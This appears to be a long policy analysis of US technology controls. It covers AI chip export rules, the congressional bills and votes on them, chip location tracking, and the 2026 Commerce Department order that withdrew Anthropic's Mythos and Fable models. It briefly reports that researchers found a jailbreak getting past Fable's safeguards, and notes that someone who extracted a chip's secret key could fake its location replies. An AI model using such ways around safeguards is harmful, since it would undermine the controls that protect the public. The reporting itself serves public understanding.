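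Foreign substitutes exist for American AI models too. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba have published the weights of capable models, so an American ban would push some users towards Chinese developers. But a foreign encryption program could fully replace an American one, whereas an open-weight model that is a year behind the best American model can't do everything the better one can. The wider the gap, the more a ban could delay the spread of the most capable models. Even a temporary ban might then "buy time", as the National Research Council hoped export controls on encryption would.

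The comparison starts to weaken when it comes to running the software. A home computer in the 1990s could run PGP, but the largest AI models need expensive servers to work at a useful speed. Officials who couldn't stop people from downloading a model might still be able to stop a company from running thousands of copies in a data centre. That would do little to control smaller models, which people can run on their own machines.

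### Where the comparison fails for training runs

People could write encryption software without special facilities. Zimmermann produced PGP from published papers, and hundreds of foreign companies later made similar products. Frontier AI training, by contrast, depends on very large data centres, which officials can find, inspect and, if necessary, switch off.

A fixed limit on training compute would also become looser over time, whereas the 40-bit limit on encryption became stricter in practice. As computers improved, 40-bit encryption protected people less, so customers pressed for a higher limit, and officials could satisfy their critics by raising it. Officials would have to keep lowering a compute limit as training grew more efficient, which might provoke new opponents every few years.

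CALEA is a better precedent than Clipper for rules on training because it applied, as those rules would, to a few large companies with equipment that is hard to hide. But it is a closer match for a reporting rule than for a licensing law. CALEA made phone companies do extra work but let them keep selling the same service, and a reporting rule would do much the same to frontier developers. A licensing law could keep a company's main product off the market, which would give the company a much stronger reason to fight it.

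Clipper is still relevant to proposals to build controls into AI chips, such as one that stops a chip working without regular authorisation. Blaze defeated the NSA's design with a sample card and an ordinary computer. A company that owns thousands of controlled chips would have far more money to spend on finding a flaw than he did. Foreign buyers might also reject chips that the US government could switch off, as Clipper's critics expected them to reject phones whose calls it could decrypt.

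### Companies, voters and victims

By 1996, officials who wanted to restrict encryption faced a largely united industry, whereas AI companies are divided. Some of their leaders have called for slower development, and rival groups with industry money fought each other in the 2026 elections. A strict AI law could therefore have business support that Clipper never had. But the export limits hurt nearly every software company at once, and a training limit that hurt all frontier developers might unite them too.

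The public also favours AI controls, such as safety tests before release, far more than it favoured Clipper. But polls are not a reliable guide to what Congress will do. Congress passed CALEA, a wiretap law that conflicted with the views of most people in one poll, and left encryption alone after most people in the Newsweek poll wanted less of it. In both cases, public opinion mattered less than whether the policy disrupted products that companies sold and people used.

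The largest difference between limits on encryption and limits on AI may be in who gets hurt. Limits on encryption directly harmed the people they applied to, because weak keys exposed their messages to thieves. Some of the damage outlasted the rules. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could trick some modern browsers and websites into using weak 1990s "export-grade" encryption that programmers had never removed. Limits on AI would also deprive users of useful models, but supporters mainly want to prevent harm to bystanders who may never have used the technology.

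By at least one measure, strong encryption proved much less dangerous than officials had feared. Blaze cites the federal wiretap report for 2010, which covered 3,194 wiretaps. Police encountered encryption in six of them, and it never stopped them from getting the evidence. These figures probably understate the problem, because investigators who expect encryption may not ask for a wiretap. But the government had lifted most of its encryption controls ten years earlier, so people could see roughly what happened without them. If strict AI controls were in force and no disaster occurred, supporters could credit the controls, opponents could say the danger had never existed, and it would be hard to show which side was right.

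## Why do export controls on AI chips win votes from both parties?

Officials have a much better chance of controlling exports of AI chips than of encryption software, because chips are physical objects that only a few companies can make. Chip controls are also unusually popular in Congress. Republicans can support them to hold back China's military, while Democrats can use them to restrain Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, and President Trump's dealings with the company. Both parties can support the controls without settling how to regulate AI at home.

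### Thresholds, licences and a few suppliers

Companies need a licence from the Commerce Department to send certain goods to certain countries. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides which goods need one, reviews applications with other departments and investigates violations. For AI chips, its main test is a score called total processing performance (TPP):

$$\text{TPP} = \text{trillions of operations per second} \times \text{length of each number in bits}$$

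Chips can do more operations per second on shorter numbers, so the export rules compare chips by multiplying their speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length of the numbers in bits. Nvidia's H100, which many companies have used to train AI models, does about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. Since October 2023, exporting chips that score 4,800 or more to China has required a licence, as has exporting some lower-scoring chips that pack a lot of computing into a small area.

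The supply chain makes export controls on AI chips enforceable. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all the best ones, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest patterns. The United States also claims authority over foreign-made chips if their makers used American technology. Officials can therefore stop most legal sales by giving orders to a handful of companies.

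They have much less control over the traders and data-centre operators who handle the chips afterwards. In March 2026, prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

### From Biden's rules to Trump's bargains

The Biden administration's first chip export rules, in October 2022, covered chips that were both very powerful and very fast at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia slowed the connections on the versions it made for China and kept selling them. A year later, officials removed the connection speed criterion, and Nvidia designed the much weaker H20 to fit the new limits.

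In January 2025, a week before leaving office, Biden's officials issued a far broader rule on the "diffusion" of AI. It gave 18 close allies almost free access to chips, capped sales to most other countries, including India, Poland and Switzerland, and kept the ban on China and other adversaries. Nvidia and other American companies complained about losing sales in friendly markets. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule, but it kept the restrictions on China.

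Trump first tightened those restrictions. In April 2025, his administration required a licence for the H20, then said in July that it would grant them. The following month, Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales to China. In December, Trump allowed sales of the far more powerful H200 in return for 25 percent. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so officials arranged to collect the money as an import tariff when the chips, made in Taiwan, pass through the United States on their way to China.

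| Policy | Most powerful Nvidia data-centre chip available to China | Approximate score |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 rules | H800 | 15,800 |
| October 2023 rules | H20 | 2,400 |
| August 2025 bargain | H20, with 15% of revenue to the government | 2,400 |
| December 2025 bargain | H200, with 25% to the government | 15,800 |

The second bargain raised the score of the best chip Chinese companies could buy almost sevenfold. They still couldn't buy Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, such as the B200, which scores about 36,000. They had also been renting Nvidia chips in foreign data centres, which let them use the chips without importing any. The controls were tightened again on November 19, 2026, and advanced chips now need a licence if they are for data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final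 Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

This restriction could hurt Chinese developers. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses remote access entirely. Because these sources were not speaking publicly, they may have had less reason to exaggerate the damage than Chinese companies do when they lobby against a rule.

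### The bills and their votes

Members of Congress responded to Trump's bargains by trying to write limits into law. Lawfare describes this as a bipartisan effort to restrict a policy that broke with years of agreement between the parties.

| Bill | Main sponsors | What it would do | Vote or outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | Sens. Jim Banks (R) and Elizabeth Warren (D) | Make chipmakers offer advanced chips to American buyers before Chinese ones | In the Senate's 2025 defence bill, but not the final version |
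| Remote Access Security Act | Rep. Mike Lawler (R) | Let the Commerce Department control the renting of chips over the internet | Passed the House 369–22 in January 2026 |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Rep. Brian Mast (R) and Banks | Give Congress power to block sales of advanced chips to adversaries | House committee, 42–2, in January 2026 |
| Chip Security Act | Reps. Bill Huizenga (R) and Bill Foster (D); Sen. Tom Cotton (R) | Require ways to check where exported chips are | House committee, 42–0, in March 2026 |

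These margins are far larger than any domestic AI safety bill has won in Congress. The vote on the AI OVERWATCH Act is the most revealing of the committee votes because the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, had publicly opposed the bill (Roll Call, 2026), yet at most two Republicans on the committee voted against it. Huizenga's *UNANIMOUS* gives the Chip Security Act vote as 42 to 0, whereas Bloomberg Government reported a voice vote. Neither mentions any opposition.

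Committee votes are still a weak test of support, since a member can please China hawks by approving a bill that party leaders may never bring to the floor. The GAIN AI Act had got further, passing the full Senate with support from both parties as part of the annual defence bill in October 2025. House and Senate negotiators dropped it two months later under pressure from Nvidia, which had White House support. In December 2026, Banks told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the company had "spent $5 million dollars, hired dozens of lobbyists" to fight his bill.

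### The defence bill of December 2026

The National Defense Authorization Act, which sets military policy and spending levels, appeals to sponsors of chip bills because Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. In the House, most of the chip bills moved separately through the Foreign Affairs Committee, while in the Senate their supporters concentrated on the defence bill. Banks got the AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate version in July 2026, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reports that Nvidia and its rival AMD then lobbied the administration to remove or soften the chip provisions.

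By October, the full House had passed its defence bill and the Senate's had cleared committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*), so the Senate could still change its version when a scandal broke in November. Huang resigned after reports of a relationship with Alice Huang, a businesswoman whom American authorities suspect of spying for China. Beijing denies that she is a spy. She had been an executive at Megaspeed, an Nvidia partner suspected of helping China get restricted chips. Nvidia reinstated him 11 days later, after Trump vouched for him.

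The scandal helped the bills' supporters. House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of a "developing consensus" in favour of limits (The Korea Times, *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction*, 2026). The Senate bill's managers proposed an amendment that included chip security requirements and a ban on sending certain very powerful chips to countries of concern (Mollenkamp, *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify*, 2026). On December 3, Republican Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the measures for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). His committee oversees export controls, and his was the last approval the sponsors needed.

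Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes the agreed terms, based on reporting by Bloomberg:

- The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. It would also restrict remote access.
- The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad.
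- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of foreign chipmaking machines in China, after giving allies 150 days to adopt similar rules. Negotiators had already replaced a full ban on servicing with a licence requirement.

Congressional leaders had not yet published the bill's final text on December 4. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, saw as high as a 65 percent chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) also quotes Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, who thinks Trump will have to sign the bill because he wants more money for defence and the war in Iran.

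Trump vetoed a defence bill in December 2020 over unrelated provisions, and Congress overrode him by 322 to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate. Congress could also override a veto of this bill, but it would have to act quickly because its current term ends on January 3.

### Why the coalition holds together

China hawks want to deny Beijing advanced weapons and surveillance tools. Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, compares chip sales with arms sales, over which Congress already has a formal say (House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America’s Technological Dominance* (2025)). Many Democrats share this concern and also see the revenue deals as favours to a rich company. In September 2026, Warren pressed Trump to confirm that Huang would have no part in talks with China, according to Mills.

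Groups that worry about AI safety have a further reason to support the controls, since fewer chips in China means fewer developers racing to build the most capable models. One of them, Americans for Responsible Innovation, gave Republicans a fact sheet before the vote on the AI OVERWATCH Act. Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026) reports that the fact sheet cited China's admission that it couldn't beat the United States in AI without better chips, and argued that the bill would strengthen Trump's AI action plan.

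Huizenga and John Moolenaar, who chairs the House's China committee, made the same argument for the Chip Security Act in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). They could present a vote for tracking chips as a vote for the president's plan, which made it safer for Republicans than a vote to regulate AI companies.

Some American AI companies also support chip controls. Anthropic has long argued for them. Microsoft and Amazon backed the GAIN AI Act, which would have given them priority over Chinese customers for scarce chips. Their support is therefore partly commercial, and it gives the controls backers who would lose something if the controls ended.

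Opponents think the controls will help China's chip industry. Huang has said that blocking Nvidia would surrender the world's largest semiconductor market to Chinese products that can already do much of what Nvidia's chips do, according to Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* (2026). Sacks and other White House allies similarly argued that China should stay dependent on American technology. Many free traders also object to the government deciding who may buy a commercial product.

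The dispute is about how fast Chinese companies can replace the chips they lose access to. If Huawei could make enough good chips within two years, a ban would delay Chinese developers only briefly, and Nvidia would permanently lose the Chinese market. The ban would matter much more if Huawei needed ten years. Chinese developers have tried to rent Nvidia chips abroad, which suggests that domestic chips are not yet an adequate substitute, at least at the scale they need.

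### Tracking where chips go

A licence controls who buys a chip first, but the buyer may secretly resell it. At a Senate hearing on December 3, Huang acknowledged that smugglers were bringing computers with Nvidia chips into China. The Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require a way of checking where chips are, according to Legis1. It counts 17 Republicans and 13 Democrats among the bill's backers.

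Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three possible methods in the draft: inspecting data centres, having companies attest to where their chips are, and having chips answer a signal. The third method is the hardest to cheat. A server in a known place sends a message to the chip, which signs its reply with a secret key and sends it back. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so if the reply takes 10 milliseconds to arrive, the chip can be no farther away than

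$$\frac{200{,}000 \text{ km/s} \times 0.01 \text{ s}}{2} = 1{,}000 \text{ km}$$

A smuggler can delay a chip's reply to a server, which makes the chip look farther away, but can't make the reply travel faster than the fibre allows. A server in Singapore could therefore confirm that a chip was in the region and not in Beijing, over 4,000 kilometres away. If the smuggler disconnected the chip, the missing replies would give officials a reason to inspect.

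The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group to which Nvidia belongs, called the proposed requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Foster, a physicist and a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this." They never put it in writing. Nvidia has since weakened the feasibility objection by announcing, on November 30, that it would require companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to use software that can track the chips for government audits. *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs* (Dille 2026) places the announcement in the week of Huang's testimony, when the company had a strong reason to look cooperative.

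Other objections are harder to answer. Location checks don't show who is using a chip, so a data centre in Malaysia could pass every check while renting its computing power to a Chinese company. Someone who extracted the secret key from one chip could fake its replies from another place. Foreign customers may also distrust hardware that reports to the US government. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoors" in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied building any.

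The agreed version of the bill allows inventory monitoring instead of location tracking. This would cost companies less and worry foreign customers less, but it would catch fewer smugglers, because inventory records are easier to falsify than the time a signal takes to arrive.

### Durable, but easy to loosen

The licence requirement for exporting the most powerful chips to China has survived a change of administration, the withdrawal of the diffusion rule and both of Trump's bargains. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, which only required developers to report information, on his first day back in office. So the strict control on chips has lasted longer than the mild control on models.

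The chip controls that survived may have done so because they fell mainly on China, which has few defenders in Congress. The diffusion rule, which collapsed, imposed caps on friendly countries and on many American companies' sales to them.

But the level of restriction was never secure. In the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, Congress exempted most export rules from the usual requirements for public comment and from most court review. That lets a president tighten them quickly, as Trump did in April 2025, and loosen them just as quickly. The revenue bargains made the restrictions even less secure, because the Treasury now earns money when the administration approves a sale. Nash (2026) reports in *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* that documents show the administration had approved huge chip sales to Chinese companies.

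A statute would be harder to reverse, but the defence bill's terms offer less protection than its margins of support suggest. If the bill became law in December 2026, an 18-month ban on Blackwell chips could expire in June 2028, while Trump was still president. Congress's 30-day window may also offer little protection. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), Congress has been able to overrule an executive decision only by passing a measure that the president can veto. It has never stopped an arms sale through its formal power of disapproval. In 2019, Trump vetoed three attempts to block sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and the Senate failed to override him.

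### What would carry over to controls at home

The main political advantage of chip controls is that most of the losses fall on foreigners and a few companies. ASML expects about 20 percent of its revenue this year to come from China, but it is a Dutch company, so Congress has less reason to protect its sales. Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China, although it still made $2.4 billion there last quarter from less advanced chips. American AI companies benefit because they can buy the chips that Nvidia can't sell in China. A cap on the computing power used to train American models would lack this political advantage, because it would hurt every frontier developer, their suppliers, and customers waiting for better products.

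Nvidia alone defeated the GAIN AI Act in 2025, even though the bill's costs fell on few companies and two of the largest technology companies supported it. A united AI industry would be a much stronger opponent of a domestic licensing law. Only a spy scandal weakened Nvidia's position, and supporters of domestic controls can't count on a similar event.

The defence bill would be easier to reuse. Its leaders could add mandatory testing of models for help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, since these are plausibly military concerns. A general pause on AI development would fit less well. Negotiators settle the final text largely in private, which helps sponsors with powerful allies but gives lobbyists a last chance to remove a provision. In 2025 the bill was also a possible way to preempt state AI laws, so supporters of strict controls are not the only ones who could use it.

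Export controls on chips could also help the government enforce a domestic limit on compute. Officials would already know how to rate chips, and might have tested ways to locate them. The remote access rule requires data-centre operators to consider how much computing power they supply to particular customers, which is close to what a regulator would need to know about a large training run. But these powers apply to exports and foreign companies. Extending them to chips used in the United States would take new legislation, and would expand a policy against smuggling into the kind of surveillance of American businesses that libertarians fear.

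The argument about China is the hardest one to apply to domestic AI controls, because it also counts against slowing American developers. Johnson, for example, favours limits on chip exports but rejected a domestic moratorium in September.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that denying chips to China would give democracies a lead that they could use to develop AI more carefully. On this view, chip controls would let the United States slow its own AI development without falling behind China. But politicians would have to be willing to give up some of the lead, and the hawks who supply many of the Republican votes for chip controls want to keep it.

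## What happened when the Trump administration restricted frontier models in 2026?

At the start of 2026, the Trump administration's policy was to avoid interfering with AI companies. In June it asked those companies to submit their most capable models for review before release, and ten days later it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models that people were already using. Congress had passed no new law for either step. The two actions show that even a government hostile to regulation may intervene when a model alarms it.

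### The executive order of June 2

The policy change began with Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at finding security flaws in software that the company called it too dangerous to release publicly. By early May, White House officials were briefing Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on plans for oversight. According to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), some officials wanted the government to have first access to new models but no power to block them. The Commerce Department also announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

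Trump planned to sign an AI executive order on May 21 but called off the ceremony hours beforehand. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) describes an overnight campaign against the order by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the former White House adviser David Sacks. Sacks reportedly dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted". Trump said he didn't want a "blocker" that would get in the way of the US lead over China.

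Twelve days later, he privately signed almost the same text. The main change cut the government's early look at a model from up to 90 days to up to 30. Some people in the industry had wanted 14. Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance who now works for the lobbying firm BGR, concluded that Sacks had won the battle over timing but "lost the war".

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), sets up a voluntary form of pre-release review. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their ability to find and exploit security flaws. Developers can then give the government access "for a period of up to 30 days" before they release the model to other trusted partners, which the government helps to choose.

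Some officials had compared the plan to a Food and Drug Administration for AI, so the order includes a clause to rule that out. Nothing in the section on frontier models may be read to authorize "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. But the clause applies only to that section. The order also preserves every power that agencies already have under other laws, and the Commerce Department soon used one of them.

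### The letter of June 12

On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company to get a licence before any foreign national could use Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards against misuse for hacking. The requirement covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees.

Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from Americans at such short notice, so it shut off both models for everyone that evening. Its less powerful models stayed available. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic objected to the recall of a product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people".

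The department had sent what export lawyers call an "is-informed" letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it privately tell a company that a particular kind of export now needs a licence, without first publishing a rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* explains that officials regularly send such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. The June order was unprecedented in its breadth, as it applied to every foreign national in the world.

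The letter relied on two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

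### Security threat or punishment?

Lutnick acted after Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and a rival developer, warned officials that Fable's safeguards could fail. Researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reports that, according to the administration, Anthropic didn't respond seriously to the warning.

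Anthropic disputed the danger. It said the jailbreak it reviewed essentially consisted of asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws, and had revealed only a few minor, known vulnerabilities. It added that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. Outsiders could do little to judge which account was right, because the letter gave no details of the threat.

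Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau that administers export controls, defended the decision at a House hearing in July. He said it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call." S&P Global (2026) reports that he also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the decision, and said such letters don't require that review.

Critics suspected that the administration was punishing a company it disliked. In February, Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models because the company wouldn't let the Pentagon use them for "any lawful purpose" and wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a designation the company is fighting in court. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) also notes that Sacks had accused Anthropic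 of being "woke" and of using fear to win regulations that would favour it.

Even Dean Ball, the former Trump adviser who supports transparency rules, said he couldn't tell whether the letter was an attack on Anthropic or reflected extreme concern for national security. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, thought the company had brought it on itself by describing its product as a munition.

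On June 26, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, which is evidence that the government's treatment of Anthropic wasn't purely a vendetta. But that request came before release, while Anthropic received an order that shut down products already in use. If GPT-5.5 could do the same things as Fable, security alone doesn't explain why only Anthropic needed a licence. Officials may have been both sincerely alarmed and less patient with a company they distrusted.

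### Is a chatbot's answer an export?

If someone in the United States gives a foreign national controlled technology or source code, US export law treats it as an export to that person's home country. This is called a deemed export, and it occurs only if there is a "release" of the technology or source code.

Fable's users send it questions and get answers, but never see its weights or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it a considerable stretch to treat this exchange as a release. The Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet isn't an export if nobody transfers the underlying technology. In January, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to give the department authority over remote access, which suggests that many members thought the department had none.

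The government's best reply is probably that enough access to a model eventually reveals the technology behind it, through distillation. In distillation, a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and uses the answers to train its own. Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of doing this. But the same could be true of ordinary software. A skilled engineer can often work out the source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet export rules don't treat sharing that version as a deemed export.

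The letter also relied on a provision about military intelligence in a short list of countries, yet it applied to users in Britain and Canada. Biden's abandoned diffusion rule would have given officials a firmer basis for controlling the weights of advanced models, but it didn't cover people who only used a model.

Four members of Congress objected to the lack of notice. In a letter to Lutnick, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked whether the department had followed the 2018 act's procedure for controlling an emerging technology, which includes consulting other agencies and notifying the public. They also asked whether officials had given Anthropic the evidence and a chance to fix the problem.

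On June 23, Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. It argued that the department had exceeded its powers, and that Fable and its answers were "informational materials", which a related sanctions law exempts to protect free expression. According to thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5*, Ball thinks the First Amendment raises the most important legal questions in AI, because a language model produces language. A free speech claim may be easier to make for a model's answers than for its weights, because people can read the answers. But the department dropped the licence requirement a week after the suit, which probably left the court with little to decide.

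### Who objected, and to what

The congressional letter came from two Democrats, Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu of California, and two Republicans, Jay Obernolte of California and Scott Franklin of Florida. At the July hearing, Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before paying for more enforcement.

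Most of these complaints were about procedure. The four members wanted to know what the standard was and whether it would apply to everyone, and they didn't deny that the government might sometimes need to restrict a model. Anthropic went further and repeated its view that the government "should have the ability to block unsafe deployments", provided a statute made the process fair and transparent. But libertarians such as Adam Thierer object to the power itself as well as its arbitrary use.

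Other governments discovered how much they depended on Washington. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports frustration among European officials and other allies, who didn't know when they would regain access. American officials had worried that Anthropic had given Mythos to a partner with close links to China, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company. Ball found it absurd that an administration willing to sell advanced chips to China would keep the British from using American models. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, warned that the order would persuade Chinese-born researchers to leave American companies and return to China.

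OpenAI gained little from its rival's trouble. It told the government that reviews like the one it faced were not sustainable, and described the limited release of GPT-5.6 as a "short-term step".

Polling from those weeks is only indirect evidence of what the public thought of the order. Verasight ran its survey on June 18 and 19, while both models were offline, but its question about blocking risky AI systems didn't cover an unexplained order to one company.

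### The retreat

The administration lifted the controls in two stages. On June 26, Lutnick let more than 100 American institutions use Mythos 5, and he let their foreign employees and Anthropic's use it too. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable stayed offline. On June 30, he withdrew the licence requirement for both models, 18 days after imposing it. Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

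Anthropic made concessions in return. It added filters that block more cybersecurity tasks but would also send some routine coding requests to an older model. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that the company also promised the government pre-release access to models and safeguards, information about misuse and resources for joint research. It isn't clear which of these changes satisfied officials.

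The administration may have ended the order quickly because it found the shutdown too damaging to American customers and allies, or because the order was a bargaining tool that officials no longer needed once Anthropic agreed to cooperate. The concessions suggest that bargaining was at least part of the reason. Either way, the episode doesn't show whether a strict control can last, because the administration never tried to make this one permanent.

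### The secret framework

The White House announced in early August that it had finished the voluntary framework required by the June order. On August 4, it briefed more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, but it refused to publish the text.

Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) describes the framework based on accounts from people who attended the briefings. It covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly. During the 30-day review, a model would stay in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who used it. Officials from several agencies would take part, and no single office would be in charge.

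Open-weight models are exempt. This is odd from a safety standpoint, because nobody can recall published weights, so review before release matters more for them. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* that officials were considering covering them later.

There is no public list of companies that have joined, so participation is hard to measure. Before the framework was ready, OpenAI had worked with officials on GPT-5.6, which it released more widely on July 9, and Google had given them early access to a cybersecurity model, 3.5 Flash Cyber (Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Anthropic had promised access, so three leading developers were cooperating in some form. Companies outside the briefings had less reason to volunteer, because they didn't know what they would be agreeing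 to.

Participation is also less voluntary than the order implies. At the July hearing, Kessler said companies now know that his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the order's pathway. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026) reports that Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, calls this a system of "soft compliance" in which a company can't really refuse once the White House sees a security risk.

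Critics who want very different rules all objected to the secrecy. Thierer told Semafor that the administration was creating a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" that would be more burdensome than Biden's approach. *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* (Londoño, 2026), from the Cato Institute, argues that hidden tests invite suspicions of favouritism and can't reassure the public. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable safety rules, also demanded publication of the framework, and in September it helped lead a letter from more than 25 groups on the left and right. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) points out that large companies had seen the rules while most smaller and open-source developers had not.

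Officials also told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's small testing office, to pause its public reports on models while the order takes effect, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

### What remains in force

The June order still stands, but Conner (2026) reported in *The Many Open Questions* that the framework remained unpublished in mid-October. Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Trump's September accord with AI companies calls for internal controls, outside audits and board oversight but creates no new regulatory requirements.

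Trump then chose his director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, to lead a task force on what the president now calls "super intelligence" (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). The group adopted its charter in October (Gold, *White House's AI task force gets to work*, 2026). The task force gives companies someone in government to deal with but no rule they can rely on.

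Lutnick's letter cut off access to two models for users around the world within hours, which no bill in Congress could have done. It worked so quickly because one American company controlled the servers the models ran on. The letter would not have had this effect on an open-weight model.

The administration could restrict models quickly because it had no public standard to follow, but the lack of one also made the restrictions weak. Developers still don't know what would trigger another restriction, how long it would last or how to appeal. No agency, auditor or company has a settled rule to defend if the administration loses interest or a new president revokes the June order. But the power Lutnick claimed didn't come from that order, so revoking the order wouldn't stop a future commerce secretary from sending another letter. Only Congress or a court could settle whether the Commerce Department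 has that power.

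## Which earlier federal restrictions on technology lasted?

The licence requirement for Anthropic's models lasted 18 days, which is too short to show whether a federal restriction will last for years. Restrictions on older technologies have longer records. Congress has kept nuclear reactors, new medicines and machine guns under strict control for decades. But it ended the requirement for a seat belt device about a year after cars began to carry it, let a ban on assault weapons expire, and passed a law on TikTok that two presidents declined to enforce.

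### Atomic energy

After atomic bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, hardly anyone in Washington wanted to leave the technology to private companies. The dispute was over whether soldiers or civilians should control it. The War Department's May-Johnson bill would have let military officers run a new atomic commission and imposed long prison terms for breaches of secrecy. Many of the scientists who had built the bomb lobbied against the bill because they feared military control and thought the secrecy would cripple research. President Truman withdrew his support, and Senator Brien McMahon, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a rival bill in December 1945.

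McMahon's Atomic Energy Act passed the Senate without objection and the House by 265 to 79, and Truman signed it on August 1, 1946. It gave a civilian Atomic Energy Commission ownership of the uranium and plutonium that could fuel a bomb, and of the plants that produced them. Senators had made the bill's secrecy rules harsher after news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada. Information about making atomic weapons became "Restricted Data" unless the commission released it, even if a private citizen had worked it out alone.

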